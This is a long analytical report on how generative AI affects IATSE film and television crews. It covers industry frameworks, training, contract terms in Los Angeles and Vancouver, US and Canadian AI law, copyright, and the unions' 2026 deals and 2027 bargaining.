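### The Kennedy group's framework

In November 2023, just after the strikes, Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute, began a series of private meetings about AI to bring filmmakers and technologists together. The first was at the artist Refik Anadol's Los Angeles studio, and later ones were at the institute. A larger event in August 2026 had 120 participants, and the group then released its first public document, *Human Generative Workflows*.

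The group argued that the term "AI" covers too many different things, from noise reduction in ordinary editing software to an artificial performance that replaces an actor. It proposed three categories for AI in finished footage:

- **Utility techniques** solve technical problems that have a correct answer, such as cleaning up sound, sharpening a picture or removing a wire.
- **Human generative workflows** use generative models under an artist's detailed control, as in *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.
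- **Machine generative** work comes from prompts alone and replaces human creative work.

The group thinks work in the first two categories can generally be copyrighted and work in the third probably can't. This gives studios a financial reason to keep people in control, since they want to own what they make. The distinction also suggests asking where in the process people used AI, who they were, and how much control they had. These are better questions than whether a production used AI at all, and Arnold could put them to studios in the quarterly company meetings.

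But the categories concern authorship, and a tool can do well on authorship and still eliminate jobs. The document lists rotoscoping among the utility techniques, the least controversial category, although some visual effects artists are paid to do it. At the other end, a human generative workflow might need only one artist to make the decisions that establish copyright, even if ten artists used to work on the same shots.

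The focus on finished footage also leaves out illustrators, since studios can use generated images for storyboards and early designs without putting those images on screen.

The group set aside what it called "labor transition", along with training data, licensing, consent and economic policy, saying these were equally important and needed their own discussions. It recommended starting the conversation on consent with artificial performances by actors, where it thought agreement was closest. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it leaves the crews' main worry for later.

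Crews as a group seem to have had little part in the framework. Rushfield, a journalist who attended the meetings on condition that he not reveal who was there, said the participants included Oscar-winning filmmakers, actors, studio executives and major names from Silicon Valley. He also mentioned unions, but didn't name a crew union. Mira Lane of Google said the American Film Institute was neutral ground for the meetings because all the guilds are on its board of trustees, but being on the board doesn't mean they helped draft the framework. The full list of participants is secret, so individual craftspeople may have attended, and the document does name labor organizations among those who should shape what happens next.

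Magpie, a commentary site, found the framework sensible but doubted that filmmakers, or perhaps even the studios, would be the ones to decide. The document is a nonbinding proposal, but the union could use it in bargaining by adopting its vocabulary and adding a column for how many people each kind of tool leaves employed.

### Who trains crews, and who pays

IATSE treats training members and shaping the tools as separate tasks. In its 2023 principles, which Below the Line published in full, the union looks to its education department and Training Trust Fund to prepare members for AI. Employers usually fund such trusts through contributions set in union contracts. The joint committee with the studios is supposed to design further programs, but the Basic Agreement's paragraph on paying for them is unfinished.

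Some training happens at single events, such as Local 891's AI day in 2025 and the Baltimore workshop in 2026. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft planned sessions for union leaders and workers on how AI works and where it is going, with online materials. Their plan also included hands-on workshops for particular careers from 2024 through 2026, and work with the American Federation of Teachers on technical education.

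A day of talks can help a costumer recognize generative AI and know when to call the union local. Learning to use a tool well in one's own craft takes practice on real material, and learning a new craft can take months or years. At Irvine, Arnold promised crews "tech literacy training", which covers recognizing AI and knowing when to call the local, and perhaps some of the skill of using a tool.

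One participant in Baltimore lost some fear of AI, which is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether a course leads to work. Attendance figures and satisfaction surveys wouldn't show this either, because people often enjoy a course that does nothing for their careers. The union would need to compare how many days members worked and how much they earned in the year after a course with the same figures for similar members who didn't take it.

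Comparing members who take an AI course with those who don't could mislead, because those who sign up may be more ambitious or better connected and might have found more work anyway. If 200 people applied for 100 places, the union could fill the places at random and follow both groups for a year. If their average earnings then differed by more than chance would produce, that would be good evidence of the course's effect. The training funds and benefit plans probably already hold much of the data, since employers report hours when they pay contributions.

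### What retraining can do when a task disappears

Suppose ten visual effects artists spend all their time on rotoscoping, and a new program does 75% of the work, the figure a senior artist gave Narayan and colleagues. Only two and a half full-time jobs would remain, even if the union trained all ten artists to use the program. The studio would need four times as much rotoscoping to keep everyone employed.

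Training could still help union members win the remaining work ahead of non-union competitors, and help older artists keep up with younger ones. That helps them, but it mostly shifts the loss to someone else.

The other artists need different work. Someone who has spent years tracing the edges of moving objects has a good start in compositing, the job of combining separate images into a convincing shot. That move is realistic if studios are short of compositors, but if AI is also reducing the number of compositors, the artist may finish the course and face more competition for the same jobs. Moving into a physical craft, such as lighting or set construction, may be safer from AI but means starting again near the bottom, often in another local with its own members waiting for work.

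Training also costs workers more than the course fee. A freelancer who spends three months in a classroom loses three months of possible work and the contacts that come with it, and may also lose health coverage by falling short of the hours required to qualify. Even with free tuition, workers still have to pay rent, so a program for displaced workers would need to pay them while they learn.

Retraining therefore works best when it leads to a job. A studio that introduces rotoscoping software could agree to train four of its artists as compositors, pay them during the training and hire them on its next film. Without that commitment, the artists bear most of the risk that the union and the studio have prepared them for the wrong job.

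## Laws in two countries

A studio's promise to retrain its artists would bind it only where the contract applied. John Lewis, the union's director of Canadian affairs, raised this kind of limit when he welcomed Arnold's appointment in the IATSE notice. He warned that companies with members on both sides of the border may deploy an AI technology in one jurisdiction and not in another.

Lewis didn't name a company that had done so, but the concern is reasonable. The major studios film in both countries, and a studio that can't use a tool in a certain way in Los Angeles may be able to get the same images made in Vancouver. Union locals could end up competing to accept the looser terms. Even if no studio plans this, a tool used for a season in one country will look like normal practice by the time it reaches crews in the other.

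### A series made in Los Angeles and Vancouver

If a streaming series does its early design work in Los Angeles and films in Vancouver, the Los Angeles artists work under the Basic Agreement. Most of the Vancouver crew work under the *Master Agreement* (2025) of the British Columbia and Yukon Council of Film Unions (BCCFU), which bargains for IATSE's Locals 891 and 669 and a Teamsters local.

The Vancouver contract has an AI article too, and most of its wording comes from the American one. According to BCCFU's *General Memorandum of Agreement of April 1, 2025* (2025), a producer may require employees to use AI but may not require prompts in a way that displaces a covered employee. As in Los Angeles, an arbitrator can't restrict the tool itself. The main differences lie elsewhere:

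| | Los Angeles | Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Private meetings with each company about AI | Every quarter | Twice a year |
| Paying for AI training | Unfinished paragraph in the contract | Referred to an industry training society |
| Notice of changes that affect many workers | No fixed period in the AI article | At least 60 days, under provincial law |
| End of contract | July 31, 2027 | March 31, 2028 |

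Now the producer wants an image generator to make the storyboards. If the producer orders an assistant in Los Angeles to write the prompts and lets the Los Angeles storyboard artist go, that breaks the Basic Agreement's rule. Giving the same order to an assistant in Vancouver may break neither contract. The Basic Agreement limits what a producer may require of people it covers, and the Vancouver assistant isn't one of them. The Vancouver contract protects "any covered Employee", which most naturally means someone working under that contract, and the Los Angeles artist doesn't.

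On this reading, the artist has no claim under either contract's rule on prompts. The Art Directors Guild would instead have to argue that the studio had improperly sent the work elsewhere. A Vancouver artist who lost a job because of prompts written in Los Angeles would face the same problem. IATSE could close this gap by negotiating a rule in both contracts that protects anyone it represents in either country.

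Arnold could compare reports from the two cities. But the company meetings are confidential in both countries, so she might not be able to tell the council in Vancouver what she had heard in Los Angeles.

The contracts also end on different dates. If American crews win stronger AI terms in 2027, Vancouver crews could still work under the 2025 wording until the following spring, and a studio might prefer to do its AI work there in the meantime.

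Vancouver's training arrangement is more definite than the one in Los Angeles, though modest. Employers on a television series pay the training society five cents for each hour worked, up to a limit. For a crew of 200 working 60-hour weeks, they would pay $600 a week to cover all kinds of training. The parties only recommended that the society review funding for AI courses.

### British Columbia's 60-day rule

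The 60 days come from section 54 of British Columbia's *Labour Relations Code* (1996). As Mondaq's *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* explains, the section applies when an employer plans a change in working terms or job security for "a significant number of employees" under a union contract. The employer must notify the union at least 60 days ahead, and the two sides must then meet in good faith and try to develop an adjustment plan. According to Young Anderson's *Labour Board Clarifies Temporary Layoff Notice Obligations* (2020), a plan can include alternative measures, severance pay and counseling.

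This rule is valuable because of its timing. BCPSEA's *Layoffs Legislative Requirements* (2021), a guide for the province's public school employers, advises giving notice before the final decision, whereas a crew member's right to consultation begins only after the producer has decided to require an AI system.

The rule may still miss many film jobs, since three illustrators on a crew of 200 are probably not a significant number. The province's labor board also decided that Tolko Industries hadn't broken section 54 when it temporarily laid off many workers without the 60 days' notice. The section also exempts some terminations, possibly including those of people hired for a single short job. The Vancouver contract has its own clause on technological change, which provides for notice and a consultation committee. A sideletter confirms that an AI system can trigger the clause but, as in the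 United States, exempts temporary trials.

Animation workers at Titmouse Canada, who belong to the Canadian Animation Guild (IATSE Local 938), have a stronger right to notice. According to *AI protections summary*, the studio must tell them in writing beforehand if a role will require generative AI. They can then ask for a consultation on how to do the assignment without it. The summary describes the terms as "in lockstep" with those of IATSE's film unions, but neither studio contract in the example requires this written notice.

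### The proposed ban on state AI rules

In the United States, the union spent much of 2025 trying to preserve the states' power to regulate AI. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. IATSE opposed it early on, pointing out that it would stop states from enforcing existing laws as well as passing new ones. The ban would have affected protections that union contracts can't provide, such as rules for companies that have never signed one, but it would have left the AI articles in those contracts in place.

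IATSE then joined the AFL-CIO and 18 other national labor organizations in a letter asking the Senate to remove the ban. They wrote that states had begun to address issues such as worker surveillance, digital impersonation, discriminatory hiring and job losses caused by algorithms. Arnold told IATSE Local 695 that the union's political department had also gotten members to contact their senators.

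Duffy reports in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* that Senate Republicans had meanwhile tied compliance with the ban to federal money for internet infrastructure. On June 30, Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz proposed a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) argued that states might still be unable to enforce the laws the exemptions were meant to protect. In a June 30 letter to senators, the AFL-CIO (2025) called the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original.

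By that evening Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and was sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate passed it 99-1 at about 4:30 the next morning, July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republicans who had broken with their party gave deepfakes, jobs and states' rights as their reasons.

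Loeb congratulated members on "a hard-fought victory", and Arnold presented the vote as a return on their contributions to the union's political fund. IATSE was one of many groups in the campaign and the vote was 99 to 1, so it is impossible to say how much its calls mattered. The union had also asked for the same bill to include tax measures to bring film and television production back to the United States, a narrower cause than opposing the ban, but the Senate majority left them out.

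### Federal override at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. IATSE agreed with the order that the country needs a national framework and that federal policy should protect copyright. But the union called blocking the states before Congress acts "an invitation for lawlessness". In the same week as the order, Congress had kept a similar ban on state AI laws out of the annual defense bill.

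In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules may already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

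Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it drops many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have influenced Colorado's legislators, though they may also have had other reasons to change the law.

In Congress, the leading proposal comes from representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would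 stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

For crews, the bill's exceptions matter more than its main rules. States could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI, including a studio that buys an image generator, so a state law requiring studios to warn crews about a new tool would probably still be valid. This is less certain for a studio that builds its own tools, as Netflix now can, because a court might treat it as a developer.

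In November, Trahan proposed a further change that would let the federal law override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which improves the proposal's chances, although President Trump can still veto it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that state laws will continue to differ, but that a federal standard is now possible.

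### State laws that reach crews

Few state laws directly address AI's effect on crew jobs. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects artists' voices from AI misuse, so it helps singers far more than crew members such as grips. California's AB 2602, in force since 2025, applies more broadly to people who provide personal or professional services. It makes a contract term unenforceable if three conditions are met: the term lets a company use a digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the uses in reasonably specific terms, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union contract that deals with replicas.

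That last condition means the California law most helps people working without a union contract. The studio contracts' rule on consent to scanning already covers IATSE crews. Neither law prevents a studio from generating storyboards that imitate nobody's face or voice, which is the more common threat to storyboard artists.

### The AFL-CIO's principles

The AFL-CIO set out what it wants from governments and employers on October 15, 2025, in eight principles that Arnold listed for Local 695's members:

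1. stronger labor rights and more collective bargaining;
2. limits on harmful uses of AI at work;
3. protection for copyright and other intellectual property;
4. training designed around workers;
5. a voice for workers in AI research and development;
6. transparency and accountability;
7. good practice when governments buy AI;
8. protection of civil rights and democracy.

The fifth is close to Arnold's own proposal that crews help design tools. IATSE's leaders concentrated on the third and commented through the federation's coalition of professional employees' unions. The published text calls for AI companies to get explicit consent and pay compensation before they train on creative work. It argues that copyright supports creative workers' pay, health care and retirement.

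The principles are not binding until a legislature or an employer adopts them. The administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, around the time her office, which advises Congress on copyright, released a report on AI. IATSE called for her reinstatement but acknowledged that the reason for her dismissal was unclear.

### Why copyright helps crews only indirectly

If the law requires AI companies to get consent before training on a work, a novelist who owns the copyright to a book can refuse, but most crew members can't because their employer usually owns what they make on the job.

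Suppose a set designer draws the inside of a spaceship for a studio film. If an AI company copies the drawing without permission, the studio can sue, settle and keep the money. If the studio licenses its archive to that company, the studio gives the consent and collects the fee. If the studio trains its own model on the drawing, it is using its own property. A stronger copyright law would improve the studio's position in the first two cases and change nothing in the third. The designer gets a share only if a contract provides one.

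Crews still have some reason to support stronger copyright. Studios that lose income to AI copies of their films have less to spend on new films. Producers also pay the crews' pension and health plans a share of what some films earn from later sales. And some members own the art they make outside their jobs.

The Canadian Animation Guild drew this distinction in its submission to the Canadian government, published in *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry. The guild wrote that AI companies had used both its members' independent art and the work they had made for studios. It had found members' names on a list of artists connected with the image generator Midjourney, and that list had become evidence in an American lawsuit.

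The guild asked for a law that would let developers train only on licensed work, with the rights holder's consent, and require them to keep records of what they used. It generally wanted copyright to cover only human work. In a storybook with human text and AI pictures, for example, only the text would be protected.

One of its proposals would partly solve the problem of employer ownership by denying copyright to any image generated using work that artists made for hire before generative AI came into use. The artists wouldn't need to own their old drawings to benefit, because a studio that wants to own its new designs would have a reason to hire people again. But the rule would be hard to enforce, since image generators learn from huge numbers of pictures and nobody can easily show which ones contributed to a particular design.

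The guild also argued that artists can't check whether a model's training data contains protected work, and that they wouldn't have time to try on any production schedule. The Vancouver film contract later addressed part of this problem by requiring producers to cover employees' legal costs, on conditions like those in the American contracts.

The government's report on the consultation, published in February 2025, showed sharply divided views, according to Khan (2025) in *Feds release report on stakeholder concerns regarding copyright and generative AI policies*.

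### Canada's federal plans

Canada's federal government has done a lot on AI in 2026, but mostly about its effects on consumers and children. In June it introduced an AI strategy, a privacy bill and a bill to keep children under 16 off social media (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). It also moved to block rules that would have made streaming services help pay for Canadian content. That decision could have a larger effect on the amount of work for Canadian crews than anything in the AI strategy.

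Canada's AI bill addresses harmful content from chatbots and how chatbots should respond to users in crisis, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step' but safety advocates say more work needed*. In July, AI minister Evan Solomon asked Canadians for their views on the transparency of AI systems (The Canadian Press, *Human or AI bot?*, 2026). By September he was promising a digital regulator "with teeth" (Nichols, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, 2026).

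None of these measures is mainly about AI at work. A transparency rule might help a crew member find out whether AI generated a design, but it wouldn't give a displaced artist severance. Provincial labor law covers most private employers in Canada, including film producers, so the union has to make its case on jobs to provincial governments in Victoria or Toronto as well as to the federal government in Ottawa.

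### What a union officer can do about a law

Lewis already spends a good deal of time on this work. *John Lewis*, a page on the lobbying tracker Lobbied, counted 49 communications on IATSE's behalf in a year. That count measures effort rather than results, and some of the communications were probably about subjects other than AI.

Arnold can add technical knowledge to this lobbying by explaining to legislators how studios use a tool and suggesting wording for bills. She can also ask members to write to their representatives and collect examples of how studios use AI. The Canadian Animation Guild used reports from its online form to tell the government which AI programs studios were trying and at what stages of production. With reports from both countries, Arnold could do the same on a larger scale, and could warn a province about a practice that had already caused trouble in California.

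Legislators would still have to decide whether AI companies need consent to train on creative work, who can own the results, and how much warning workers must get. IATSE can bargain for some of this with the studios, but a small effects company with no union contract only has to follow the law.

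## AI terms in the 2026 contracts and the 2027 talks

IATSE can next negotiate its AI terms with the studios in 2027. In 2026 the studios agreed to AI terms with the writers, actors and directors in four-year deals, all reached without a strike. Negotiators tend to start from what the last union accepted, so those terms suggest what the studios may offer crews. IATSE won first contracts in 2026 for visual effects workers at Apple Studios and remote artists at DreamWorks.

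### The writers' contract

Members of the Writers Guild of America (WGA) approved their contract on April 24, according to *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026). The WGA contract runs until May 1, 2030 and keeps the 2023 AI protections, under which a studio can't force a writer to use AI.

The new AI term in the 2026 contract between the WGA and the AMPTP requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for training a generative AI system (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any".

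This duty applies only if an outside firm pays for the license and the system is a commercial product open to the public. A studio doesn't have to notify the guild if it trains its own model on its scripts or licenses them to a sister company. The clause also sets no deadline, so a studio could apparently tell the guild after signing the license.

The guild could presumably file a grievance if a company skips the notice. But a company meets its obligation by sending the notice and holding the meeting, even if it pays writers nothing.

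If the guild asks, companies must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss their use of generative AI. The clause preserves the guild's right under federal labor law to request information it needs to enforce the AI article. IATSE has that right too, and a specific request about one production might yield more information than a general meeting.

A crew version of the notice could cover drawings, edits and sound recordings. It should also cover AI training inside the company, since Netflix now owns an AI developer.

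### The actors' contract

SAG-AFTRA's contract runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030, and contains much more on AI, most of it about digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines these as digital copies of a performer's "voice and/or likeness".

Under the old contract, producers could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the actor. They will need the actor's consent on productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The new contract also requires producers to pay the actor at least the union's daily rate for using a replica they didn't create, such as one the actor already had. They must also pay residuals (payments for reuse) if a live performance would have earned them.

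Two other changes fix the 2023 wording. Producers can now build a replica from footage shot for the film, so the new text confirms that the protections apply even without a scan. The 2023 wording also let producers alter a performance without new consent if they stayed within what was "scripted", which a studio might have claimed included a script written after the shoot. Under the new text, the actor must have received the script by the last day of performing the scene.

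Requiring consent can't protect actors from a performer invented by AI, because there is nobody to ask for it. The contract calls such a performer a "Synthetic" if it seems to be a real person, resembles no identifiable performer, is not voiced by a human, and fills a role for which the producer hired nobody. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood.

Producers must notify the union and bargain before they use a Synthetic. They have also agreed not to give one a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film over both a live performance and a replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more money than a human actor would have earned.

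Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly Tax", a payment into a fund equal to the wages a production saved. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said the AMPTP wouldn't consider it because studios weren't yet using synthetic performers. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the agreed process to take about a month, long enough to disrupt a shooting schedule.

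The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argued that the uncertainty is "itself a deterrent", because a company can't know how an arbitrator will rule. Actors face the same uncertainty, and an early ruling could set a low standard. A studio could also hire one voice actor for a generated character, which would seem to take the character outside the definition of a Synthetic.

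### The first contracts at Apple and DreamWorks

The Apple Studios contract includes the AI protections in the Basic Agreement, according to *Apple Studios VFX Workers Secure First IATSE Union Contract* (Lang, 2026). The visual effects workers it covers therefore have the same rule on prompts as studio crews.

The group had 17 workers when it began organizing in June 2024. It included data wranglers, who manage the files from a shoot, and witness camera operators, who film reference footage for effects artists. Apple declined to recognize the union voluntarily, so the workers held an election that August. All 12 who voted chose IATSE, but the contract took another two years.

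Loeb praised the Apple contract's "enforceable standards", the Labor Heritage Foundation reported. On AI, those standards are only as strong as the 2024 wording, and they leave the same gap as the Los Angeles and Vancouver contracts. Apple might break neither its own contract nor the Basic Agreement if it told an effects worker to generate storyboards and let a storyboard artist go.

If the yearly raises are the only terms that stay tied to the Basic Agreement, a stronger AI rule won in 2027 wouldn't apply to Apple's workers until they renegotiated their own contract.

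The DreamWorks contract covers animation artists who work from home around the country. *Organizing success* (Robinson, 2026) reports that they ratified it on August 21. The lowest-paid artist's rate will rise from $40.82 an hour to $62.22, and the artists get the same health and pension plans as staff on the studio's campus.

Robinson lists no AI term among the gains. Anthony Holden, a story artist on the negotiating committee, said remote workers now had "the same terms" as their union colleagues. If those terms include the Animation Guild's AI rules, DreamWorks can require the remote workers to use any AI system.

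More first contracts will follow. On-set effects workers from several *Star Wars* productions joined IATSE in July and are due to bargain with their employer (Ray, 2026, *‘Star Wars’ On-Set Visual Effects Workers Unionize With IATSE*). Production staff at Sony Pictures Animation voted to join the Animation Guild in August. These groups may copy whatever AI wording IATSE wins in 2027, including its weaknesses.

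### Whether the unions conceded too much

The harshest criticism of the writers' and actors' deals came from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist news site. *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026) accused union leaders of having "abjectly surrendered" because they accept the companies' control of the industry and act as "extensions of management". It urged members to form committees independent of their unions. The article replied to The Hollywood Reporter, which had attributed the quiet talks to shrinking employment, the cost of health plans and new leaders on both sides.

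Both unions describe the four-year term as a trade. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called the contract "a very strong deal" in the union's *Summer 2026* (2026). The studios had asked for a fourth year for stability, and the union said it agreed only after they made the extra year worthwhile. According to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, the writers' committee accepted four years in return for money to preserve the health fund. The guild expects an extra $321 million for the fund, including $280 million in new money from the companies.

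The website is right that the unions were bargaining from a weak position. Most of the writers' minimum rates will rise by about 10.9% over four years and the actors' by about 12.6%, while in 2024 crews won 15.2% over three years. The writers used much of their bargaining power on health care, and their one new AI term entitles them to a notice and a meeting.

The actors won a right to refuse dubbing by digital replica, which they had failed to get through their 2023 strike, so "surrender" is a poor description of their AI terms. Production was already shrinking, and another strike would have cost members wages they could hardly spare. Independent committees would have faced the same problem.

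The ratification votes don't settle the argument. SAG-AFTRA reported that 91.42% of returned ballots favored the contract on June 4, but Dalton put turnout at about 19%. Roughly 17% of eligible members therefore voted yes and fewer than 2% voted no. The other 81% didn't vote, and may have been content, resigned or busy.

At DreamWorks, 90 of 108 eligible workers voted, and 97% of them, or about 81% of everyone eligible, approved the contract. That is a much clearer endorsement, but the contract was easy to support because it was the workers' first and gives some of them a 52% raise.

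### Why an actor's consent has no simple equivalent for crews

An actor's consent has value because a replica copies one identifiable person. A studio that wants that person's face or voice can't substitute someone else's, so the actor can refuse or name a price. The actor can also recognize the copy on screen and prove whose it is.

A grip might lay track so that a camera can move through a doorway. If the studio generates the shot with AI instead, the grip loses that day's work, even though the studio copies no grip's face or voice and needs no particular grip's permission.

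An AI model could learn from the record of an editor's cuts. But the director and producer also shaped those cuts, and the studio usually owns them. A model trained on thousands of films hardly depends on any one editor's work, so one editor's refusal to allow training on their cuts would probably change nothing.

A sound mixer mainly records other people. If a studio clones a voice from the recording, the actor can object. The mixer chooses where to place the microphones and how to balance them, and that work isn't part of anyone's likeness.

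Individual consent could still work for a model trained mainly on one illustrator's paintings, because the studio would be using an identifiable person's work and might want more work in that style. For most crew members, IATSE would do better to negotiate rules that protect jobs regardless of who holds them.

### Terms that crews could borrow

The actors' rule on Synthetics is the best model because it applies when the producer has hired nobody, which is where IATSE's rule on prompts is weakest. A crew version could require a producer to notify the local and bargain before using AI for a whole job the craft normally does. The producer would have to show that the result offers something a union artist couldn't provide, even with the same software.

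This would help a storyboard artist on a show that planned to hire none. It would do little on a film that hires two illustrators instead of ten, because a script doesn't set the number of illustrators the way it sets the number of roles. Only a minimum crew size would address that loss directly.

The writers' contract is a precedent for minimum staffing. It already required some shows to employ two writers during filming, in addition to the showrunner who leads the series. The 2026 deal extends this to more pay-television and streaming series from January 2027, according to the WGA. Studios would probably resist similar minimums for dozens of crafts, but IATSE could start with the few that image generators threaten most.

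The actors' rule on damages would also be useful. Suppose a studio saves $40,000 by illegally replacing a storyboard artist and has an even chance of losing the grievance. If it would owe only the artist's lost pay of $40,000, it would pay $20,000 on average and still gain $20,000. Damages of $80,000 would cancel the expected gain. If the union discovers only half of such cases, damages would have to be $160,000.

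The Directors Guild of America said its deal secured directors' control over AI-generated footage and a training program paid for by employers (DGA, 2026). Its national board unanimously recommended the deal in June.

| Term from 2026 | Possible version for crews | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Producers stay responsible for an actor's replica after transferring it, unless the union approves the new owner | Producers stay responsible for a model trained on one artist's work | Helps only if the contract also limits what the model may do |
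| Producers can't use an actor's replica during a strike if they need consent and the actor could refuse to work | Producers can't use such a model to do a striking artist's job | They could switch to a general-purpose tool |
| Directors control AI-generated footage | Department heads approve AI material in their own craft | Could conflict with directors' control, and gives assistants no say |
| Employers pay for a skills program | A fixed employer payment for AI training | Trains people without creating jobs |

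The training payment is probably the easiest to win. The studios have accepted the principle for directors, and the Basic Agreement already has an unfinished paragraph that still needs a funding rule.

### Bargaining a year after the other unions

IATSE's two studio contracts expire on July 31, 2027. By then the writers' contract will have 33 months left and the actors' 35.

The separate date could weaken crews because they can't threaten to strike alongside writers and actors, who struck together in 2023. The studios can also offer IATSE the terms they have already agreed with the writers, actors and directors, and say that nobody else got more. According to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), talks with the actors paused on March 15 and resumed on April 27. The writers' agreement is dated April 4, during that break, and the directors reached theirs on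 June 9. The studios also know that the other unions will ask in 2030 for anything they give crews now.

On the other hand, crews can stop filming on their own by striking. The studios paid for four years of stability, and a crew strike in the second year would disrupt that stability. IATSE will also have an extra year of evidence about AI and may see how the rule on Synthetics works in practice.

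The union's Broadway stagehands just timed their negotiations well. They kept working under the expired contract, authorized a strike in October, and settled before the lucrative holiday weeks (Phillips, 2026, *IATSE Reaches Tentative Agreement for Broadway Stagehands*). A strike would probably have closed most Broadway shows.

Film crews could likewise work past July and strike at a worse time for the studios. But a strike would take longer to hurt a streaming service than a theater, because the service can keep showing its old films and the new ones it has already finished, while a theater permanently loses the ticket sales from each canceled show.

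AI could also weaken some crafts' leverage in a strike, because a studio might use image generators to continue some design work. Grips and lighting technicians can still shut down a set by staying home, so the crafts most exposed to AI depend on less exposed colleagues to hold out for stronger AI terms.

Negotiating separately in 2027 probably hurts crews more on pay than on AI. The 2026 deals give the studios a clear pattern for raises, but none of them addresses smaller art departments or AI-generated storyboards, so IATSE can reasonably argue that its members need different AI terms.

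If the next crew contract runs three years, it would end on July 31, 2030, a month after the actors' contract and three months after the writers', so the unions could coordinate. A four-year contract would end in 2031 and leave crews to negotiate alone again, which gives the studios a reason to offer something in exchange for the extra year.

Four years is also a long time to keep the same AI rules. In July 2023, four years before the coming deadline, ChatGPT had been public for only eight months. If IATSE accepts a fourth year, it could ask for the right to reopen the AI article halfway through the contract.

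### Preparing for 2027

IATSE had published no AI demands for the 2027 talks by early December 2026. Apart from Arnold's work, its public preparations include the firearms experts and the editors' reporting form. When IATSE announced its partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, it promised news of "worker-engagement efforts", which might include a survey of members.

The directors spent more than 18 months preparing and bargaining, with a negotiating committee of 70. SAG-AFTRA began hearing members' concerns in 2025, a year before its talks. IATSE must put its proposals in writing by May 1, so Arnold has less than five months to help shape them.

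Arnold could begin by collecting evidence of how studios already use AI. The studios rejected the Tilly Tax because, they said, it addressed something that wasn't happening, and they could say the same about a rule on storyboards. A dozen documented cases would make that argument difficult. Each case should identify the production, the tool, who wrote the prompts, and who did the job on the previous season. She would have to get the cases from crews because the company meetings are confidential.

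Arnold could also help the union's lawyers define displacement. One possible rule would count a worker as displaced if AI does tasks that someone in that job did on the previous season, and the producer hires for fewer hours as a result. Studios would dispute whether AI caused the cut in hours, and a new series would have no previous season for comparison. Arnold can look for such gaps before the union proposes the wording in bargaining. She can also check whether the next software update would make a definition obsolete, as happened when it became possible to make replicas without a scan.

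Arnold could also test employers' claims about AI. If a studio says a generator produces storyboards as good as an artist's for a tenth of the cost, she could give the same ten scenes to an artist working by hand, an artist using the generator, and an assistant using only the generator. Directors would judge the boards without knowing who had made them, and the union would record every hour worked, including time spent fixing mistakes.

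The assistant might do well, which would hurt the union's case for keeping the artist. It would still be better to learn this in March than from the studios in June, because the union could then shift its demands toward severance or a share of the savings. If Arnold wants to use the results in bargaining, the studios should help choose the scenes and the judges beforehand. Otherwise they could dismiss the test as a union exercise.
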